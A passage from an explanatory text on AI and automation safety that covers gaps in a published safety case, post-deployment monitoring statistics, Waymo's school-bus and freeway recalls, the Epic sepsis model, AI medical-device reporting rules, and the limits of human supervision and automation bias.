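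- **A description of the setting.** It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- **A definition of the harm.** "Severe harm" had no threshold, so the reviewers supplied their own, which began at 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.
- **A criticality classification.** Nothing showed how serious a failure would be and therefore how rigorous the engineering had to be. The reviewers' own estimate pointed to the high end.
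- **An expiry condition.** The case didn't specify what change in the model's behaviour would make it invalid, although the company was working to improve some of the abilities it said the model lacked.

A safety case for the shuttles would have the first two gaps if the developer claimed that "the software" was safe without specifying whether that included the brakes or which town the shuttles would drive in.

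The reviewers also questioned the premise that people under normal supervision can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is too small to count as severe by the reviewers' definition, but the CrowdStrike crash is a clear counterexample, and nobody at CrowdStrike intended harm or hid anything. The reviewers could not tell whether the DeepMind case was meant to cover such mistakes.

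The review has limits. Google DeepMind may have done the missing analyses without publishing them, and the reviewers didn't know whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the review method, so the review isn't an independent test of that method. These limits don't affect the finding that the published case lacks a system definition and a criticality classification, which any reader can check. Without these two things, an outside reviewer can't work out how much evidence the case needs.

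## Monitoring after deployment

A safety case is partly a forecast. The shuttle company has argued that its detector rarely misses anyone, that the runtime monitor catches most of the misses, and that minibuses will take over in heavy rain. Once the shuttles carry passengers, the company can find out whether it was right. Post-deployment monitoring works as a loop:

1. Measure what the system does and what happens around it.
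2. Compare the results with what the company expected.
3. Decide whether the difference calls for action.
4. Correct the system or restrict its use.
5. Check that the correction worked, by measuring again.

The last step is easy to neglect, because by then the company believes it has solved the problem.

### What a company can measure

| Measure | Example from the shuttles | When the company knows | Main weakness |
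|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness of camera images, number of cyclists | At once | A change may not affect safety |
| Outputs | How often the detector reports a person, and with what score | At once | The output may be wrong |
| Precursor events | Emergency stops, pedestrians detected very late | Within days | Their link to injuries can change |
| Outcomes | Collisions and injuries | From seconds to years later | Serious ones are rare |

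Monitoring inputs and outputs is most useful for spotting drift, a change after deployment that can make a system less reliable. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when a rental company brings hundreds of electric scooters to the town. In concept drift, the same input comes to mean something else. For example, people standing at a certain kerb used to be waiting for a bus, but now that the town has moved the stop, they are about to cross the road.

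A company can detect data drift within hours by comparing this week's images with the training images, without knowing whether any decision was wrong. But the size of the change is a poor measure of the danger. The first snow changes almost every image and may not affect detection, while a local school's new black uniform barely changes the statistics and could be much more dangerous.

To measure performance directly, the company needs correct answers to compare with the detector's, which staff could produce by labeling a random sample of images by hand. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand and staff label 1,000 pedestrians a week, they will find about one miss a week. They would need roughly two months to notice reliably that the miss rate had doubled.

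In medicine, the correct answer may not be known until much later. The Swedish mammography trial counted cancers that appeared up to two years after screening. If a hospital's software became less accurate in January, some of the cancers it missed would not be found until two years later, perhaps after the supplier had replaced the software. Treatment can also make it hard to tell whether an alert was correct. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

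### When six events are too many

Suppose the company expects two harmful events this year, from all causes, and six occur. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of exactly k events is e⁻² × 2ᵏ/k!. Adding this up for zero to five events gives 98.3%, so six or more would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time.

The probability that the shuttles are as safe as before is a different figure, which also depends on how likely a change seemed beforehand. Suppose the company had thought there was a 5% chance that the rate would triple to six a year, and a 95% chance that it would stay at two. Six events are about 13 times as likely under the higher rate, which raises the 5% to about 41%. The company has good reason to investigate, but bad luck is still the slightly more likely explanation.

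If the company wants an automatic alarm, it has to choose between missing real changes and reacting to chance:

| Harmful events in a year that set off the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 2 | If it has doubled to 4 | If it has tripled to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |

With a threshold of six, the company would fail to notice a doubling about four times out of five. A threshold of four is more sensitive but causes a false alarm about every seven years, and false alarms can hurt people too, because the minibuses that would replace the shuttles cause four harmful events a year. On average, a three-month suspension adds half a harmful event if the shuttles' true rate is still two a year, and prevents half an event if it has risen to six. A sensible company would therefore use more than one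 threshold, perhaps investigating and lowering the speed limit at four events, and suspending the service at six.

Tracking precursor events can provide an answer much sooner. At 200 near misses a year, the company expects about 17 a month. An alarm set to go off at 28 in one month would do so by chance about once in twelve years. If the rate doubled, the alarm would have an 84% chance of going off in the first month. False alarms would be more common than this calculation suggests because near misses cluster on icy mornings and during festivals.

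False alarms also become more common with every measure the company adds. If it tracks twenty unrelated measures, each with a 1.7% chance of a false alarm in a given year, it has a 28% chance of at least one.

These calculations assume that the company counts events consistently. If staff always log half of the near misses, the company can still notice a doubling, because its baseline is low by the same proportion. A change in reporting is more misleading. Staff may log twice as many near misses after a well-publicised accident, even if the streets are just as safe, and they may log fewer if they get a bonus for quiet months. Automatic logging avoids this problem, but a shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian won't log a near miss with them. The company therefore also needs sources that don't depend on the shuttle's perception, such as complaints, police reports and other people's cameras.

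Some events need no statistical threshold. If a shuttle moves off with someone underneath it, the company should act after the first case.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had features that kept them from blocking buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because their software classified them as blocking it.

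Waymo's field monitoring identified the first known case, from 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a stopped school bus. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a car that had driven around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off, and opened an inquiry on 17 October based on that report alone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) explains that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, because the cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were adding about 2 million a week. This inference was sound, since an event that a bystander happens to film is rarely the only one. Waymo later linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the first from 25 September.

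In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The correction reached the last cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

A week later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about 19 violations that Austin's school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the new software, so the recall put the fault on the public record without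 changing the vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, and mentions another on 14 January. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (an investigation into whether a recall was adequate) covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the correction.

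The correction may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and roughly forty school weeks have passed since the last car was updated. If 40 incidents had occurred in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the agency's filing. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. Even if the rate fell sharply, the fault that Waymo had reported as corrected would remain.

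### Construction zones and the California freeway ban

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes, and again the problem returned after a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and started to reopen freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

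*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

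On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has set no timetable (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

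Later that month, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. New software had already corrected the second fault. Waymo was still working on the first, and for now it is keeping its cars off freeways.

Waymo had used the same kind of interim remedy in April, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Narrowing the operating conditions works immediately and gives engineers time to test a permanent fix.

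### Where Waymo's loop worked and where it failed

Waymo's internal monitoring worked well. The company found the first known school-bus case without being alerted by a citation, and its engineers noticed the rising rate within weeks. Outsiders depended on luck and on schools to detect violations. The violations in Austin became known because the school district documented them. The bus in the January incident, for example, had cameras that film any vehicle passing its stop arms.

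Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board compared its cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps to judge the overall danger, but comparing them with Waymo's earlier software was more useful for finding the fault, because the behaviour had appeared only with the August release. Either comparison requires knowing how often the cars encountered stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for this number for each car. Twelve citations would be alarming after 1,000 encounters but much less so after a million.

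Waymo was inconsistent in its decisions. In May, it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In November, its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after the incident on Route 101, and California imposed its ban two days later. Waymo was quick to make corrections, however, because it can update its whole fleet in under two weeks, whereas a conventional recall depends on owners bringing in their cars, which some never do.

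The final check was the weakest step. Waymo tested the school-bus correction before releasing it, but both faults returned, or similar ones appeared, after the company had described a remedy to NHTSA. A company can decide in advance what would show that a fix has worked. Suppose its cars had been passing one in every 500 stopped school buses. By the rule of three, 1,500 encounters without a violation would rule out the old rate with 95% confidence, and a large fleet would meet that many buses quite soon. Until then, the company could restrict its cars, for example by keeping them off streets near schools at the start and end of the school day.

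Small fleets have a harder time confirming that a repair worked. The detector's weakness at dusk caused 0.8 harmful failures a year. If the shuttle company retrained the detector and counted only harmful failures, it would need nearly four years without one at dusk to rule out the old rate. If there were also 80 near misses a year at dusk before the repair, two weeks without any would be enough, though a realistic repair would only reduce near misses.

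### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it thoroughly.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model set off alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. The hospital had all the records it needed to measure this, but could not have predicted the model's performance there from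 Epic's figures.

The pandemic then provided a clear example of drift. In a second study, Wong's team looked at 24 hospitals in the weeks around their first COVID-19 cases. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. It couldn't tell from the number of alerts how many were wrong, because the remaining patients were also sicker, but it could tell that staff would soon start ignoring the alerts.

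Even outcome data can overstate a model's accuracy if researchers ignore timing. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they used its scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 50% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood test for infection. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

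In 2022, Epic overhauled the model, changing the definition of sepsis and recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients. Local training should reduce the mismatch between the training data and the patients, but it also makes one hospital's test results weaker evidence of how well the model works at another. A small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to test its own version properly.

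### Recalls and reports for AI medical devices

Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by late 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

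Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use. They also show that someone was checking for faults after release. A device with no recalls may work well, or nobody may be checking whether its answers are right, so recall counts don't show which devices are safer.

Reports of individual adverse events are even harder to interpret. Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports to the FDA about AI devices and judged that AI may have contributed to the event in 25% of them. Another 35% didn't contain enough information to tell. A hospital that reports a missed stroke may not know which software version analyzed the scan, and the doctor may not know that the software was wrong. David Lyell and colleagues traced 82% of 266 safety events to the data entering the device, such as poor-quality images. This supports monitoring inputs, which a hospital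 can do without waiting for a diagnosis.

Correcting a device creates another problem, since a significant change normally requires a new FDA review. A manufacturer might therefore leave a drifting model alone. Congress addressed this in 2022 by letting the FDA approve future changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". FDA guidance from December 2024 describes three parts for AI devices:

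- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner
- the method for developing, testing and installing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the risks will be controlled

The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it keeps to the plan. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

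Such plans speed up the fourth step of the loop and require the manufacturer to choose its pass mark before it sees the results. They don't help with a fault nobody foresaw. Waymo could have planned to improve how its cars predict other drivers' behaviour, found that the new version met every target in the plan, and still released a car that drove past school buses if no target covered school buses.

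### What companies must report

| Rule | What a company must report | Usual deadline | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on driverless vehicles | Serious crashes, such as those with a death, hospital treatment or an airbag deployment | 5 days | Not covered |
| The same order | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage | Monthly | Not covered |
| US medical-device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | 30 days | Covered, if a repeat could kill or seriously injure |
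| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Not covered |

NHTSA relaxed the crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have a few days, rather than one, to report serious crashes, and driverless operators no longer have to report minor crashes below a damage threshold. The delay matters little if companies tell the agency informally first, as Waymo did when its car hit the child in Santa Monica. It told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The damage threshold saves companies and NHTSA from processing trivial bumps, but some of those bumps are precursor events that NHTSA will no longer see.

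A larger gap is that the order covers only crashes. It doesn't require companies to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody, which helps explain why NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. The medical-device rule does cover malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again. A similar rule for driverless cars could require companies to report certain violations, along with the number of times their cars had faced the same situation. Any such rule would rely on honest reporting, and Cruise's omissions showed that regulators can't take that for granted.

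Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, following a written plan. The original Act required the European Commission to set a compulsory template for that plan. The 2026 amendment made the template voluntary, although the plan is still compulsory. A company that makes one diagnostic program can now write a plan that suits it, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans or notice what is missing. The Act also doesn't specify how much deterioration should trigger action.

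Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They have two days to report widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Otherwise, a company could overwrite the faulty software before investigators had examined it.

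Like the other high-risk duties, both articles will have little effect before December 2027 and won't directly cover the shuttles.

A provider's ability to monitor also depends on how it distributes its system. In explaining its ban on AI systems that generate intimate images, the European Union suggests that providers could track and report misuse if they keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website. A developer can't monitor use in the same way when people download its model and run it on their own computers.

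### Whether monitoring reduces harm

Many monitoring systems produce records but lead to few changes. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' medical records with hospitals' own incident reports. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff often didn't recognise the others as reportable, so a hospital could believe it was monitoring safety while missing most injuries. Few of the events that were reported led to changes in policy or practice.

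There is better evidence for correcting faults once someone has found them. Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva studied recalls of ordinary cars in the US and estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.8% to 1.6%. An effect this small is plausible because defects cause only a small share of crashes. The researchers could not assign recalls at random, so part of the effect may come from drivers who became more cautious after hearing of a recall.

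The strongest evidence that monitoring results and responding to them can prevent harm comes from surgery. Antoine Duclos and colleagues randomly assigned 40 French hospitals to continue as usual or to monitor their results with control charts, graphs that show when a rate has moved outside its normal range. Surgical teams received the charts regularly and met to discuss them. Across about 155,000 patients, the monitored hospitals reduced deaths and other major complications by 0.9 percentage points more than the others, or one patient in every 114. The trial is good evidence because it compared similar hospitals and measured harm to patients.

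AI systems may not benefit as much. Surgeons who see a bad chart can change how they operate the next day. A hospital that sees its sepsis model deteriorating can raise the alert threshold or switch the model off, but it usually needs the supplier to repair it. The shuttle company can usually make repairs itself if it writes its own software. If it buys the detector from someone else, it will usually need the supplier to repair it, so its contract should give it access to the performance data and set a deadline for corrections.

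## Training operators and the limits of human supervision

If the software and its automatic safeguards fail, the shuttle company still has its staff. An attendant on board may be able to press a stop button, and an operator in the control room can order a shuttle to wait. Operators of AI systems do quite different jobs, and they tend to make different mistakes:

| What the operator does | Example | Typical mistake |
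|---|---|---|
| Makes a decision with advice from AI | A radiologist reads a mammogram that software has already scored | Accepts wrong advice although the image contradicts it (automation bias) |
| Watches a machine act | An attendant rides on a shuttle with a hand near the stop button | Stops paying attention because nothing ever happens |
| Answers a machine's questions | A remote assistant tells a stopped car whether it may go | Gives a wrong answer, perhaps after a quick look at a limited view |

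A radiologist makes a decision about every mammogram, whereas an attendant may go months without pressing the button. A remote assistant often deals with a vehicle that has already stopped. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, for example, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. Neither task needed a split-second reaction, so the assistant's distance from the scene mattered little.

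### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is so hard. She considered factories and aircraft in which a person takes over when the automatic controls can't cope. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave people the tasks that were too difficult to automate.

The tasks that automation leaves to people require more skill than routine work, but people learn and maintain that skill by doing the routine work that automation takes away. A company also installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check its work. If a computer processes more information, and faster, than a person can follow, the supervisor can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

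Better automation makes these problems worse. At one harmful failure per million kilometres, a shuttle has one every 25 years, so an attendant could spend a career on board without seeing one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### The argument for a human supervisor

Companies and legislators often treat a human supervisor as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes. The argument has four premises:

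1. The supervisor notices that something is going wrong.
2. The supervisor understands the problem and knows what to do.
3. There is enough time to do it.
4. The supervisor has the authority and the means to intervene.

All four premises must hold in the same emergency. If each holds 90% of the time when the ones before it do, the supervisor succeeds only 66% of the time. The shuttle company claimed that its attendants could stop a shuttle in at least 90% of braking failures. For that to be true, each premise would have to hold about 97% of the time.

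### Noticing

Vigilance experiments from the 1940s, which Bainbridge cites, found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Employers have tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Adding artificial failures would give operators something to find, but could teach them to distrust a system that works. An automatic alarm is more dependable, although somebody has to notice when it is broken.

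The operator of the automated Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had completed a training programme that normally lasted at least three weeks, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The programme included a closed course where motorised dummies imitated jaywalkers, and trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test. After her training, she completed the crash route 73 times with the software driving and received an award for her performance. Investigators found that neither fatigue nor a lack of experience or knowledge of the system contributed to the crash.

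A television show was streaming on the operator's phone during the trip. She spent nearly a third of the time looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to avoid the crash.

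Uber's design relied on the operator in emergencies. When the software detected one, it held back hard braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. If the hardest braking it was allowed to apply could no longer prevent the crash, the software didn't use it to reduce the impact.

Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Its test cars originally carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Since Uber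 checked so rarely, it should have inferred from those 18 cases that the problem was common.

*Death By Uber 4* objects to the NTSB naming the operator's conduct as the probable cause. Green argues that anyone would lose vigilance after 72 routine trips on the same route, and that the term "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault in the operator's mind. Green is right that Uber should have expected inattention. But the operator was streaming a show against company policy, which goes beyond inattention, so it is reasonable to hold the operator partly responsible as well. Uber's decisions are still more useful to study, because any operator can get bored and the company can redesign the job to account for that.

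When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and tested at no more than 25 mph. It later limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

A second person may help less than it seems. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report. Uber's second operator had a separate job, though, and their presence would at least have discouraged the other operator from watching television.

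Drivers face the same problem in ordinary cars with partial automation, which steer and keep their distance from other vehicles while the driver supervises. In 2024, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and an affiliated institute studied crashes and insurance claims involving Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented more crashes than emergency braking and similar features already did. Inattention may cancel out the benefit, or drivers may use these systems mainly on roads where crashes are already rare.

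Monitoring drivers changes their behaviour, but they also adapt to it. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond before the car's attention warnings escalated, but often kept doing other things between warnings. Drivers find it harder to meet the requirements of a camera that tracks their eyes than those of a steering wheel sensor. The camera shows where they are looking, but it can't establish that they have understood what is in front of them.

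### Understanding

Even an operator who has been watching closely needs to know what the machine is doing. Bainbridge describes factory operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for the process. A control-room operator who responds to an alarm from one of ten shuttles doesn't have that time. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX also struggled to work out what the aircraft was doing while several alarms went off at once.

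When a machine gives advice, the operator starts from its answer, which may be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

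Experience helped, but even experts often followed bad advice. The experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals, because no patients were at risk and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of real cases in which computer readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

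The absence of a warning can also mislead people. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% when working alone and only 39% when using the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. If the effect is real, a shuttle operator whose screen shows no warning may be less likely to spot a pedestrian than one with no warning system.

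Explaining an AI system's advice doesn't reliably keep people from trusting it too much. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, people defer more to AI when its output is hard to check, and explanations sometimes increase their trust in a wrong answer.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

A supervisor who once did the job by hand may gradually forget how. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced detection software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

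The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but a change in the doctors' skill may not have caused it. The study didn't assign procedures at random, so differences in the patients or the season could have affected the results.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

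| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The difference could also be due to chance, since the Norwegian results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one.

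Some skills seem to fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. Their hands-on flying was mostly sound, but many struggled to keep track of the plane's position without the map display and to recognise instrument failures. The shuttle operators are similarly unlikely to forget how to press a stop button, but they may get worse at predicting what a shuttle will do next, a skill they need to know when to press it.

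### Having enough time

Suppose a control-room operator notices a pedestrian whom the shuttle hasn't detected. The video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the stop command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the shuttle. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels about 16 metres before it begins to brake. An operator who has to switch screens first would need several seconds more.

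Bainbridge recommended an automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. The shuttles' emergency brake therefore has to prevent collisions with people who step out suddenly. The operators can help more once a shuttle has stopped, by checking where everyone is before it moves again.

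### Authority, and being right

Supervisors can have a stop button and still feel unable to use it. If the shuttle company gives operators a bonus for punctual service, or questions them after every unnecessary stop, some will wait too long to press it. Intervening too readily also causes problems. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

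People who argue for a human supervisor also assume, usually without saying so, that the supervisor's intervention will be better than what the machine would have done. That assumption was wrong in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, according to the NTSB. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After one more vehicle had passed, the assistant replied "No", although the bus still had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo then drove past the bus, and so did the vehicle behind it.

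In this case, a person reversed the machine's correct action. The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't explained the assistant's answer. The images may have been unclear, or the assistant may have inferred from the passing traffic that the bus wasn't signalling.

Whatever the reason, Waymo could make such an error less dangerous. It should require more evidence for "go" than for "wait", because going too early can kill a child and waiting unnecessarily only loses a minute. If the shuttles sent 2,000 questions a year about stopped buses and assistants wrongly answered "go" to one in 200, there would be ten dangerous answers a year. Requiring a second assistant to agree would reduce that to one every 20 years if the two made mistakes independently. In practice both would be looking at the same blurred video, so the improvement would be smaller. Waymo could also program the shuttle to stay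 stopped, even when told to go, while its camera detects a stop arm.

Doctors can overrule good advice too. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Written cases leave out much of what doctors do, such as examining patients, but the result still shows that giving a person the final decision doesn't automatically combine the person's strengths with the model's.

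### General instruction in AI

An obvious way to keep operators from accepting bad advice is to teach them about AI's weaknesses. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

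*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some who never asked for its advice.

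The course didn't make these physicians immune, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with, so we can't tell. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they have had training in AI literacy. But a course could make doctors better at getting good answers from a model without making them better at recognising bad ones.

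Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a warning at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations again contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

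Physicians who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half the loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The lights show physicians which advice to check, which a general course can't do. They could also make physicians less careful if all three models make the same mistake and the light turns green.

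### Practice with failures, and feedback

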